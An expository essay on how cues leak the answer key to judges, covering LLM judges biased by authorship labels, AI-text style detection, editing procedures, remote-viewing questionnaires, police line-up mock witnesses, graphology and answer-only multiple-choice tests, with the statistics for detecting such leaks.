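Reading the judge's reasons would not have revealed a leak in the 2025 study, because none of them mentioned a label. In the follow-up, source labels appeared in at most 2% of any judge's reasons.

A judge's reasons can also mention a cue that had little or no effect on its verdicts. Qwen3 mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons when judging the explanations, yet swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Gemma 3 mentioned ethnicity in 25% of its reasons, and its verdicts did not shift at all. Whether or not the reasons mention a cue, they don't establish whether it affected the verdict. To find out, a researcher has to change the cue and see whether the verdicts change.

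### People and models told who wrote a story

Haverals and Martin took 30 versions of one short anecdote from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, each told in a different style, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. In the main experiment, 556 people and 13 models chose which of two versions better matched a given style. Different groups of people saw the pairs with no labels, with true labels or with the labels reversed.

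| Labels | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure bias as the gap between the last two rows, which is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models. The first two rows are more useful for someone running a blinded study, because a cue that breaks the blind usually reveals the true source. Those rows show that knowing the source lowered the AI versions' results by 7.5 points with people and 19.6 with models.

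The labels named GPT-4 and Queneau, so some judges may have deferred to a famous author. The models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but the researchers did not repeat this test with people. Queneau's book may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the unlabelled condition wasn't completely blind for them.

A second experiment used 14 models as both writers and judges. In 5,846 cases, a model judged the same two texts with true and with reversed labels, and its choice changed in 32.5% of them. The net shift towards the text labelled as human was 25.8 points, so roughly 29% of the choices moved towards that text and only about 3% moved away from it. Random variation could account for some of the changes.

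The models' reasons often changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 called the heavy phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney version "nearly incomprehensible" when the label attributed it to an AI, while other models shown the true labels praised the same spelling as authentic. When a model cited rule-following under both sets of labels, it used the argument to support a different text the second time in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

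Authorship labels swayed the models even when they were judging against a rule that anyone could check. One exercise banned the letter *e*, and GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose that version in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as written by a person. People chose it less often under the false label, 6 of 33 times compared with 12 of 31. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people were checking the rule and the models often were not.

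### Recognising AI text by length and style

Labels identify the source more clearly than most cues that survive editing, because the judge doesn't have to infer anything. But if a study asks specialists to compare doctors' replies with a chatbot's, removing the names may be of little use when the chatbot writes four neat paragraphs and the doctors write three hurried lines.

*Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) measured how much length and style can reveal. An AI agent carried out most of the study under human review, using data from earlier research on 81 people. Each person had written two texts unaided, such as a thank-you letter or a eulogy, and edited four drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini to sound more like their own writing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then imitated each person after seeing one sample.

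For each kind of AI text, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the unaided human texts, using a numerical summary of style. They tested each classifier on authors who were not in its training data. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| AI text | Style classifier | Length alone |
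|---|---|---|
| o4-mini draft | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| o4-mini draft edited by a person | 0.971 | 0.565 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.952 | 0.517 |
| Imitation by GPT-5.5 | 0.931 | 0.880 |

Length was a strong cue for GPT-5.5 even though all of its texts fell within the requested range of 100 to 200 words. A wide word range therefore does not guarantee similar lengths. Giving the model a target length for each item, based on the length of the human answer, would be safer.

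Maier and colleagues conclude that the classifier detected GPT-5.5 mostly by length and Opus by style. But a classifier trained only on Opus, for which length was almost useless, still scored 0.913 on GPT-5.5. This suggests that GPT-5.5 also has a recognisable style, much of it shared with Opus, so matching the lengths would probably not prevent detection.

These results don't show that a judge would recognise the texts, because the classifier learned from labelled examples, which a blinded judge doesn't receive. The test also only separated AI writing from human writing. On a leaderboard where people vote between unnamed models, a voter who recognised a favourite could undermine the blind, but that would require telling one model from another.

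A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Imagine an LLM judge who infers the source correctly in 88% of pairs, about what length alone would allow for GPT-5.5, and who reacts to that inference as strongly as Haverals and Martin's models reacted to labels. The AI text's share of wins would be

0.88 × 29.8% + 0.12 × 64.1% = 33.9%,

compared with 49.4% for a judge without labels. An inference is less certain than a label, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

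Earlier research that Marioriyad and colleagues cite found that LLM judges favour their own writing when texts are unlabelled, and linked this to their ability to recognise it. So labelling a text as AI-written seems to lower its chances, while a familiar AI style can raise them. A researcher who knows only that the judge could identify the source can't tell which system benefited.

### An editing procedure

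Editing gives somebody the power to change the evidence, so the procedure has to limit what that person can do.

1. Write the rules first, using practice items from outside the study. A rule should name the cue and its replacement, for example "replace any calendar date with 'that day'".
2. Choose an editor who doesn't have the key and won't be a judge.
3. Apply every rule to every item, including items that seem harmless.
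4. Record each change in a log, with the original words, the new words and the rule that required it. Store the originals separately.
5. Give the edited package to a second reader whose only task is to look for cues. If this reader finds a new type, add a rule and go through all the items again.

The editor should not have the key, because an editor who knows the target can unintentionally make the transcript fit it better. For example, they might delete an irrelevant remark about water as chatter if the target was a tower, but keep it as description if the target was a harbour. Even without the key, an editor looking for cues may work out some of the answers, but strict editing rules leave less room to act on that knowledge.

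Equal treatment matters because the editing can become a cue. Suppose an editor replaces each reference to an earlier session with a row of dots. The first transcript can't contain any such references, and later ones have more sessions to refer to, so a judge could count the rows to help put the transcripts in order. The editor should mark the removals in the log and leave no visible gaps in the judge's copy.

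The log allows critics to check the editing without relying on the editor's memory, which was impossible for years with Tart's version of the Price transcripts. They can also judge separately whether the editor followed the rules and whether the rules were good enough.

A second reader helps a great deal but can't guarantee a clean record. Marks found 24 cues in six Hammid transcripts. If an editor caught 90% of them and a second reader caught 80% of the rest, each cue would have a 2% chance of surviving, and about half a cue would remain on average. If the readers missed cues independently, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38%. In practice, both may overlook the same subtle kind of cue, which makes survival more likely. A separate test is needed to find out whether the surviving cues matter.

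The work also takes time. At five minutes per answer, the editor and the second reader each need nearly 17 hours for 200 answers, not counting any second pass.

Some cues are part of what the judge should assess. A chatbot may be recognisable because it warns patients about side effects, but the warning may also improve its answer. Deleting the warning would help hide the source, but it could also leave the judge with a worse answer to assess. The editor should keep anything that would matter to the person receiving the answer, and the researchers can report that the judge may have recognised the source.

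### What each method removes and what it costs

| Method | Removes | Leaves | Risk to the quality under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Listed words and remarks | Length, layout and style | Low for chatter, high if the words are part of the answer |
| Common formatting | Headings, fonts and bullet points | Wording and usually length | Can make a well-organised answer harder to use |
| Paraphrase | Much of the wording and rhythm | The selection of facts and ideas | Can correct mistakes, add new ones or polish weak writing |
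| Fixed questionnaire | Everything outside the questions | The habits of whoever fills it in | The judge can't credit anything the questions omit |

A program can easily apply the same formatting to every answer. How much this loses depends on what the study is testing. Removing a table matters little when judges compare the accuracy of medical facts, but the table may be a real advantage when they compare how much each reply would help a patient. The researcher can have one set of judges assess the original answers for usefulness and another assess plain versions for content, provided that no judge sees both.

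Light paraphrasing may do very little to remove stylistic cues. The participants whose data Maier and colleagues used had tried to make o4-mini's drafts sound like their own writing, but the classifier's score fell only from 0.999 to 0.971. More determined rewriting did better. Maier and colleagues gave an Opus 4.7 agent the detector's score after each attempt and let it revise five texts 20 times. Two of the five crossed to the human side of the detector's boundary, and a third came very close. The agent had instructions to preserve the content, but the researchers did not measure factual correctness, and a text that gets past one detector might not fool a different judge.

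If researchers use a model to paraphrase, it should rewrite every answer and preferably come from a different developer than the systems under test. A model that rewrites its own answers might change them less than it changes another system's. Researchers should also check the paraphrases against the originals, because a judge may favor a poor answer that the paraphraser has improved.

Narrow rules are easier to check than free rewriting. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used rules to neutralise formatting, wordiness and tone in answers scored by reward models, whose scores developers use to train other models. They kept only versions that stayed close to the original and, for maths and code, preserved its numbers. Many scores still changed substantially. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward models rely on surface features, but they acknowledge that their rules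 may sometimes have altered useful content or failed to remove a cue. A changed verdict is therefore ambiguous until someone has checked whether the two versions mean the same thing.

### The Princeton questionnaires

A fixed questionnaire removes the most cues, because the scorer never sees the text. The Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research group, which studied remote viewing for more than 20 years, adopted this method after Brenda Dunne's earlier experiments in Chicago, which had relied on human judges. When five other people re-judged 27 of the transcripts, the ranks were consistent for roughly half and varied widely for the rest.

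Dunne and Jahn describe the new scoring method in *Information and Uncertainty in Remote Perception Research*. The subject described the distant place freely, then answered 30 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it was indoors or contained water. The traveller answered the same questions at the site. A computer counted the agreements, usually giving more weight to less common features. It then compared the result with the scores from deliberately mismatched pairs of forms, which eventually numbered more than 100,000.

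The scores in the first 227 formal trials were only modestly above chance. In the simplest, unweighted version, matched forms agreed on 61.1% of the questions and mismatched forms on 56.1%. The difference is about one and a half questions out of 30, but over so many trials it was far larger than chance would explain.

The forms kept stray dates and turns of phrase from reaching the computer, but they also discarded colours, textures and anything else the questions didn't cover. As subjects got to know the questions, they began to describe mainly what they covered, and in many later trials the free description had shrunk to a few phrases.

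The results weakened as the group revised its method. The effect size here is the average number of standard deviations by which a trial beat chance.

| Who completed the form | Type of form | Trials | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders, from existing records | 30 yes-or-no questions | 59 | 0.754 |
| Subject and traveller | 30 yes-or-no questions | 277 | 0.263 |
| Subject and traveller | 32 questions, four levels | 167 | 0.134 |
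| Subject and traveller | 30 questions, ten levels | 150 | −0.009 |

Dunne and Jahn argue that the demand for precision suppressed the ability they were trying to measure. A sceptic would say that better controls removed an artefact. The trend is weaker evidence for either view than it looks, because only the first drop, about 3.4 standard errors, is clearly more than random variation. The next two are about 1.3 standard errors each.

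Dunne and Jahn themselves give an ordinary explanation for that first drop, which is that they had based the questions and the scoring on the 59 early trials. The forms for those trials were also open to an older kind of leak, because whoever completes a questionnaire from a transcript reads all the cues in it and can let them influence the answers. Five coders agreed closely on one series of eight trials, but the same cues could also explain that agreement. Leaving out the early trials doesn't remove the whole result, since the other 594 trials are still about 3.9 standard errors above chance.

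Critics therefore needed an explanation that also covered the later forms. One possibility is that the subject and traveller in each pair shared answering habits. Suppose half of the pairs call a scene noisy 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever the scene is like. Two members of the same pair will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of scenes, while forms from randomly mixed pairs will agree on only 50%. The matched forms would then look better than chance even though they contain no information about the place.

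The choice of target could also have inflated the results. In 211 of the 336 formal yes-or-no trials, the traveller chose the place, and the travellers almost always knew the subjects. A traveller might pick the sort of place a friend would be likely to describe. Dunne and Jahn reasonably answer that the trials with randomly drawn places had the larger effect, 0.516 against 0.244. They also say that a separate check ruled out inflation from shared habits.

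They dismissed most points in a published critique of the programme as irrelevant, incorrect or already answered. They said that replying to it had dampened enthusiasm in the laboratory, and that the restrictions they added to prevent further challenges were unnecessary. In the final 150 trials, the group withheld feedback until each series of five trials was over, returned every randomly drawn target to the pool and compared forms only within a series by the same two people. These restrictions remove the advantage of avoiding earlier targets. They also greatly reduce the effect of shared habits, because the mismatched forms come from the same pair of people as the matched ones.

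## Testing whether the judges were blind, and repairing a study that was not

After an editor has removed every cue they could find, the remaining cues may still be enough to reveal the key. The most direct test is to give those cues, without the content under test, to a cue-only judge, a person or model who tries to work out the key from them. Marks's remote judges, who matched the SRI transcripts using only incidental remarks, were an example. Researchers who study police line-ups, handwriting analysis and multiple-choice tests use a similar control.

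### Setting up a cue-only judge

The researcher takes the final judging package and removes whatever the judge is supposed to assess, leaving everything else in, including the order, file names and instructions. The cue-only judge then guesses the key for every item.

| Task | Withhold | Leave in | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, separate pools of four | Descriptions of the place | Dates, chatter, the list of places | 25% |
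| Matching, one closed set | Descriptions of the place | Dates, chatter, the list of places | One correct match on average |
| Comparing two answers | The wording | Length, layout, position, file names | 50% |
| Labelling, 70% of transcripts honest | The statements under test | Length, format, session details | 70% |

The last figure is 70% because a judge can reach that accuracy by calling every transcript honest. Comparing that judge's accuracy with 50% would wrongly suggest a leak.

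A researcher can hide an answer's wording by using a program to replace every letter with an x, which keeps the lengths, paragraphs and punctuation. This can't test for a leak through style, because style depends mostly on the words. For that test, the researcher can give the judge a numerical summary of each text, as Maier and colleagues did with their classifier.

The cue-only judge should know what the key records, try hard to guess it, and be at least as capable as the real judge. Otherwise, its failure to guess the key means little. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) illustrates the problem with a benchmark of 85 visual puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved nine of them at its highest effort setting and only two without the images, but the control without images ran at the lowest effort setting. At that setting, GPT-5.5 did no better with the images than without them. The control is therefore weak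 evidence that the questions don't give away the answers, because a model that can't use the picture at that setting might also miss a shortcut that it would find with more effort. Repeating the control at the highest setting would settle this.

### Mock witnesses and police line-ups

In a line-up, the police place a suspect among innocent people, called fillers, and ask an eyewitness whether the offender is there. If the suspect stands out from the fillers, a witness who remembers almost nothing can still pick the suspect.

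The standard test for this comes from a Canadian case, R v. Shatford, as Malpass, Tredoux and McQuiston-Surrett explain in *Lineup Construction and Lineup Fairness*. The eyewitness had identified the suspect but could describe the offender only as attractive. Two consultants in the case, Doob and Kirshenbaum, asked 20 people to rate the looks of everyone in the line-up, and the suspect scored well above the fillers. They then gave the description and a photograph of the 12-person line-up to 22 "mock witnesses" who had not seen the crime. Fourteen picked the suspect, when about two would have done so by guessing.

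Mock witnesses test the line-up and, as Malpass and colleagues stress, aren't meant to predict what a real witness will do. If mock witnesses can pick out the suspect from the word "attractive" alone, the eyewitness's choice is poor evidence that she remembered his face. A cue-only judge tests a judging package in the same way, and the result holds whether or not the real judge noticed the cue.

Malpass and colleagues recommend testing the line-up on mock witnesses with no description, then with a description, and also with the composite picture if the police made one. A researcher can test transcripts the same way, giving one group of cue-only judges just the file names, a second group the file names and dates, and a third group the incidental remarks as well. The step at which the guesses improve shows which cue to remove.

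*Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups* (Steblay and Wells, 2020) shows how much the information given to mock witnesses matters. Steblay and Wells took the 20 most biased line-ups from a set of 190 real police line-ups and gave mock witnesses either the eyewitness's full description or only the offender's race and gender. On average, 46% picked the suspect when given the full description and 18% when given the short one, which is close to the 17% expected from guessing among six people. But in five of the 20 line-ups, mock witnesses given the short description picked the suspect more often than chance. In one of these, only three of the six people fitted the words "Hispanic female". In the other four, Steblay and Wells could not easily tell why the suspect stood out.

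The same 20 line-ups had scored 55% in the original test. Some of the fall to 46% is probably regression to the mean, because Steblay and Wells had chosen them for their extreme scores. The leakiest items in a study tend to look a little less leaky when a new judge tries them, even if nobody has changed them.

Leaks in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Across all 190 line-ups, mock witnesses picked the suspect 21% of the time, not significantly different from chance. But 33% of the line-ups were biased towards the suspect and 24% were biased away from the suspect. Steblay and Wells added four other field studies and found a significant bias towards the suspect in 149 of 365 line-ups (41%). A cue-only judge's results therefore need checking by item, or at least by groups of similar items, as well as overall.

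The person who describes the cues should not know the key. Steblay and Wells ran into this problem when they retested 19 line-ups that had looked safe for the suspect when mock witnesses had only a brief description. They asked other people to describe the suspect's photograph under fixed headings such as hair, face and size. When mock witnesses used these new descriptions, the share who picked the suspect rose from 11% to 43%. Steblay and Wells acknowledge that their reasoning is partly circular, because a description written from a photograph will help people find that photograph. Similarly, an editor who knows the key and lists the cues in a transcript may favour the ones that point to the right answer.

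### Chance levels when some decoys are implausible

Guessing in a six-person line-up should be right one time in six, but only if all six people are believable. *Evaluating Lineups You Or Others Have Created*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, gives a real case in which 42 mock witnesses divided their choices 2, 13, 1, 14, 9 and 3. The suspect, who was fourth, received 14 choices, twice the expected seven. But one filler received 13, so the suspect was not the only one who stood out. The larger problem was that three of the fillers were chosen by almost nobody.

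Malpass and colleagues describe a measure of how many members of a line-up are plausible. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of choices that each member receives, the effective size is

1 ÷ (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + ...).

Six equal shares give an effective size of 6. The shares in this case give 3.8, so somebody who guesses among the plausible people has about a 26% chance of picking the suspect, compared with 17% in a fair line-up. The same calculation works for decoys in a matching task. If a pool contains a harbour, a church, a tower and a place that no subject would describe, its effective size is close to 3.

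UTEP recommends at least 30 mock witnesses, preferably 50, and advises against showing the description and the line-up together, because people may simply compare features one by one. Each person should also make only one choice. McQuiston and Malpass (2002), in *Validity of the Mockwitness Paradigm*, tested more than 400 students and found that those who made several choices picked the target more often than chance predicted even in a fair line-up, a false sign of bias that single choices did not produce.

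Mock-witness scores are less useful for predicting what real witnesses did. Steblay and Wells had the eyewitnesses' decisions for the 190 line-ups, and the bias scores did not distinguish between witnesses who picked the suspect, picked a filler or picked nobody. However, when witnesses saw all the photographs together, 18 of the 39 suspect identifications came from line-ups biased towards the suspect, compared with 9 of 38 when they saw one photograph at a time. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), but it fits the idea that witnesses can exploit a cue more easily when they can compare the faces side by side.

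### Handwriting analysts and the text they read

Graphologists claim to infer character from handwriting, and some employers have used them to assess job applicants. A test of graphology is meant to measure what the shape of the writing reveals, but applicants often write about their own lives, so they may mention a degree or a successful career.

*The predictive validity of graphological inferences* (Neter and Ben-Shakhar, 1989) pooled 17 studies in which 63 graphologists and 51 other people assessed 1,223 handwritten scripts. When the scripts had informative content, the graphologists' assessments correlated weakly with a general measure of job performance, at 0.15 to 0.18. Psychologists who knew no graphology did better on every dimension. In the few studies with neutral scripts, the graphologists' correlations were close to zero.

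The psychologists were not strict cue-only judges, because they could see the handwriting and might have reacted to how neat it was. *Can Graphology Predict Occupational Success?* (1986) came closer to a cue-only test. Graphologists rated bank employees from handwritten autobiographies, and so did a clinical psychologist with no knowledge of graphology. Both sets of ratings correlated at about 0.2 to 0.3 with ratings by the employees' supervisors. The researchers then extracted facts such as education from the texts and combined them in a simple formula. Without using the handwriting, the formula predicted the supervisors' ratings better than any of the human judges did.

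In another experiment in the same paper, 40 successful professionals wrote out uniform material, and graphologists tried to identify each writer's profession from a list of eight. They did not do significantly better than chance. This is what one would expect if the earlier judgments had relied on the content of the scripts rather than the handwriting, but 40 scripts is a small test. Guessing gets five right on average, and a single graphologist would need ten to reach significance. A graphologist who could identify the profession a quarter of the time, twice the rate of guessing, would get fewer than ten right in over 40% of such tests.

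In the graphology studies, judges without the claimed skill did as well as graphologists when the text was informative, and graphologists did badly when it wasn't. Either result alone could have another explanation. Graphologists and psychologists might reach similar scores in different ways, or copying text might make people write unnaturally. The two results together are harder to explain unless the useful information was in the words.

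### Answering multiple-choice tests without the questions

If a model can find the correct option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question, the options leak information about the answer.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They tested it on items it had not seen in training.

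| Benchmark | Guessing | Options alone | Share of the room above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (image and question removed) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

The last column is (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), which makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. TruthfulQA v2 has the highest accuracy partly because it has only two options, but it also has the highest value in the last column.

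The benchmark makers had tried to prevent this. In the first version of TruthfulQA, a model could often find the correct answer by picking the odd one out, so a second version replaced it. To make MMLU-Pro harder than MMLU, its makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options. More options lower the score from guessing, but they don't help much if the new ones are recognisably machine-made, as Chandak and colleagues suspect they were.

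Training makes this a demanding test of the options, because the classifier learns from thousands of answers which features go with being correct. An ordinary model taking the benchmark doesn't get this training. When Chandak and colleagues asked the same Qwen model to answer MMLU-Pro from the options without this training, it got 23%, still more than twice the rate from guessing. This doesn't show that the model would use those shortcuts when it can read the question, and Chandak and colleagues don't claim that it would.

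A much simpler baseline can reveal a smaller leak. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) tested a baseline that always chose the option that had most often been correct in the training data, without reading the question. It scored 28.1% on 3,842 questions, compared with 25.0% expected from guessing. The gap is about 4.4 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck, but it is too small to explain a model's score of 60%.

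The same study describes a useful counterpart, which pairs each question with the options from a different question. A model that relies on reading the question should then score at chance, so one that still scores well must be getting its answers from the options.

A test-taker who chooses the right answer without seeing the question may be using knowledge of the subject rather than a shallow cue. If the options are four statements about the heart and only one is true, a medical student could pick it without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 180 written chains of reasoning from models that were not shown the question and found five strategies. Some relied on shallow cues, but others involved recalling relevant facts or working out what the missing question probably was and then answering it.

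*BenchMarker* (2026) asks a model to guess the missing question as well as the answer. A second model then compares the guess with the real question and checks whether knowing the answer to one would let someone answer the other. This separates the different kinds of correct answer better than accuracy alone, although it relies on one model's explanation of its own choice and another's interpretation of that explanation. If the guessed question is wrong but the answer is right, the model is more likely to have used a superficial cue or been lucky.

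### How many items the test needs

Suppose a cue-only judge guesses which chatbot wrote the first answer in each of 100 pairs and gets 60 right. If the judge were tossing a coin, the chance of 60 or more would be

P(*X* ≥ 60) = 0.028,

or about 0.03. A one-sided test makes sense here because the researcher is looking for guesses that are better than chance. If a judge does much worse than chance, the program may have reversed the key, which is worth checking separately.

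A hundred pairs is still rather few. With a 5% threshold, 59 correct guesses are enough for significance, and a judge whose true accuracy is 60% reaches 59 only about 62% of the time. Such a study would miss a real leak in more than one case out of three. The approximate number of pairs needed to detect a true accuracy of *c* with 80% power is

*n* = {[1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*c*(1 − *c*))] ÷ (*c* − 0.5)}².

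| True accuracy of the cue-only judge | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 80% | about 15 |

Blatant leaks therefore take few pairs to find, and a check with 20 pairs before the main study is well worth the effort. A clean result from so few pairs rules out only the worst leaks. Even 50 correct out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 40% to 60%, so it would be wrong to report that the judges "could not" identify the source.

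To learn whether a whole package leaks, a researcher needs many items, and extra judges can't replace them. If ten people each guess the same 15 pairs, there are 150 guesses, but an unusual pair can mislead all ten in the same way. Researchers with only nine transcripts cannot fix this by adding judges, and should state how large a leak they could have missed. Many judges are the right choice when the question is about one particular item, as with the 22 mock witnesses in the Shatford case.

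### Asking the judges to guess

A cue-only judge measures how much the package reveals. The researcher can also ask the real judges whether they think they know the source of each answer. On the usual questionnaire, judges choose one of the possible sources or "don't know", and sometimes also rate their confidence.

Clinical researchers often summarise the guesses with an index that the biostatistician Heejung Bang and two colleagues proposed in 2004. It is

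(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers.

The denominator includes the "don't know" answers. With 60 correct guesses, 20 incorrect and 20 "don't know", the index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. It would be 1 if every guess were correct, −1 if every guess were wrong and 0 if there were as many correct guesses as incorrect ones. In this example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, so if the guesses came from cues, the blind almost certainly failed to some extent.

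A judge with no "don't know" option would get an index of 0.4 by being right 70% of the time. This comparison helps in picturing the index, but it is inexact when judges can answer "don't know", because a cautious judge may give that answer despite having a good hunch. Asking those judges for their best guess afterwards can reveal more.

The researcher should calculate the index separately for each source. If a judge reads 100 replies by a chatbot and 100 by doctors and calls 80% of each group "chatbot", the index is 0.6 for the chatbot's replies and −0.6 for the doctors'. This judge can't tell the two groups apart and merely suspects every reply of being machine-made, but the 0.6 alone would look like a serious failure of blinding. If both figures were 0.4, the judge could tell the groups apart.

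The timing of the question about source can affect both the guesses and the verdicts. A judge who has to guess the source before giving a verdict will start looking for cues, and may then judge by the guess. Asking straight after each verdict protects that verdict, but the judge will approach the next item with the question in mind. If the researcher waits until the end, judges may have forgotten what they thought, so it helps to show them a random sample of the items again. By then every verdict should be fixed, and nobody should have told the judges the results.

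These problems are smaller with an LLM judge, because the researcher can ask for the guess in a fresh context, separate from the verdict. The guess then measures whether the model can recognise the source when asked, but not whether it used the source when judging. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably show this either, because judges often failed to mention labels that had influenced them.

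The index can also be high when nothing has leaked. Suppose system A writes the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs. The judge has heard that A is the newer system, sees no cues, and guesses each time that A wrote the better answer. The judge will be right 70 times and wrong 30 times, which gives an index of 0.4. The same thing happens in medicine when a drug works and the patients who get better assume from their improvement that they had the real drug.

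Comparing the guesses with the verdicts can sometimes show that a cue revealed the source. If a judge also recognises A in many of the pairs where A's answer was worse, quality can't explain the recognition and there must be a cue. But if the judge always attributes the preferred answer to A, the judge may have inferred the source from the quality, or may have recognised A and preferred its answer for that reason. More questionnaire responses can't distinguish these explanations, so the researcher needs a cue-only judge or an experiment that changes the cue.

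### Changing only the cue

As in the tests with false labels, two versions of an item differ only in the suspected cue. Either the same judge sees both versions in separate contexts, or two comparable groups of judges each see one version. If verdicts change in the direction the cue suggests more often than in the opposite direction, the cue has an effect.

Suppose a researcher suspects that an LLM judge favours answers with headings. The judge compares 200 pairs of answers, then compares them again with headings added to system A's answers. If 30 verdicts switch to A and 10 switch away from it, A has gained 20 wins, or 10 percentage points. If headings had no effect, switches in both directions should be about equally common, and the chance of at least 30 out of 40 going to A would be about 1 in 900. It is still useful to run some pairs twice unchanged to find out how many verdicts switch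 anyway.

Counting only changed verdicts can miss a cue that shifts scores without reversing the preference. Liu and colleagues record both reversals and changes in the score margin. For a reward model, they subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's, then neutralise a feature such as formatting in the preferred answer and calculate the margin again. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.2, the original margin is 0.8. If the preferred answer scores 1.0 without its formatting, the margin becomes −0.2, a shift of 1.0 that reverses the preference. If it scores 1.3 instead, the margin falls to 0.1 but the preference stays the same.

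They altered only the preferred answers, and acknowledge that the rejected ones may contain cues too. A researcher comparing systems A and B should alter each system's answers in turn. Otherwise, a cue that helps A and another that helps B could look like a problem with A alone.

The tests also need repeating when the judge changes. Liu and colleagues used these sensitivity measurements to weight the examples while training a reward model. The model scored 73.1% on a benchmark when they updated the measurements throughout training, 69.0% with no weighting, and 66.4% when they used only measurements from before training. Those measurements became out of date as training changed the model. A developer who replaces an LLM judge with its next version has a similar problem, because the new version may react to different cues.

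Comparing judgments made with and without a cue can show that the cue reduces accuracy as well as biasing judges. *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* reports an experiment with 8,925 people. Some saw line-ups in which a distinctive suspect stood out, and others saw line-ups that the researchers had made fair using one of three police techniques. When the suspect stood out, people were more willing to pick that suspect and worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, so they had partly relied on the cue instead of their memory. Subtracting a fixed number of points from the suspect's score would not restore the lost accuracy.

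A cue-only judge and a cue-changing experiment answer different questions, so the results need not agree.

| Can a cue-only judge beat chance? | Do verdicts follow a changed cue? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The key leaks and the leak affects the score |
| Yes | No | The key leaks, but this judge makes little use of the cue |
| No | Yes | The judge has a bias, but the cue isn't linked to the key |
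| No | No | No leak found, within the limits of the sample |

The third row covers cases such as a judge who prefers long answers when both systems write equally long ones. The second row is less reassuring if the experiment changed only one of several cues, since the judge may have been using another.

### Judging again with fresh judges

If information has leaked to the judges, the best repair is usually to remove the cues from the material and have new judges assess it. The original judges can't reassess it because they may remember the items or the cues. An LLM judge can be used again if it has no memory of the first round and hasn't been trained on the results since.

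The researcher should run the cue-only test on the cleaned package before collecting new verdicts. If such a test had found no usable cues left in the Price transcripts, Tart's rejudging of them would have been much harder to dismiss.

It also helps to assign the new judges at random to the original or the cleaned version. If new judges see only the cleaned version and the score drops from 80% to 70%, they may be less skilled than the original judges. With random assignment, the difference between the two groups' scores estimates the effect of the cleaning. That effect includes the loss of any useful content the editor removed by mistake, so someone still has to compare the two versions.

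The researcher should decide how many judges to use and how to combine their verdicts before anyone starts judging, and should report all the verdicts along with the original score.

### Dropping the affected items

If only a few items contain a cue, such as 12 transcripts whose file names include the date, the researcher can drop them and recalculate, provided the judge assessed each item independently. The rule for dropping an item should be based only on the cue, because a researcher who looks at the verdicts first may find cues mainly in the items that count against the preferred result.

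In closed-set matching, dropping items after judging because they contained cues seldom repairs the study. A date that identifies one transcript also removes a target for all the others, so the leak has helped the judges with those too, and the whole set needs to be judged afresh.

Dropping every item that a cue-only judge got right may sound like a thorough approach, but many of those answers are just lucky. Take 1,000 questions with four options, of which the judge answers 400 correctly without seeing the question. If the judge knows a share *L* of the answers from cues and guesses the rest, then

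*L* + (1 − *L*)/4 = 0.4,

so *L* is 0.2. Only 200 of the 400 correct answers came from cues, and the other 200 were lucky guesses on items that might be perfectly good. With three independent attempts, only about 13 of the 800 clean items would be guessed right every time. Real attempts by the same model won't be fully independent, but shuffling the options between attempts does at least break up a habit of choosing the same letter.

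Filtering can also remove too little, because a different judge may find cues that the original one missed. HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, had so many shortcuts that other researchers created a corrected subset called GoldenSwag. The filtering removed shortcuts that prompted models could use, since they do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when asked to answer from the endings alone. But it left many that a trained model could use. When Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier on the endings, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

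*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found a similar problem with legal questions. The researchers showed five further models only the options from 8,128 accepted items. Three models had an excess of 3.1 percentage points or less, but GPT-5.4 had an excess of 10.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of 24.0. To test whether these two stronger models had memorised the questions, the researchers hid an option and asked for its wording. Gemini reproduced it almost word for word in only 8.6% of 406 items and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. The researchers found no evidence that memory explains the excess, but they note that a conclusive test would need an equally capable model whose training data ended before July 2024, and none was available.

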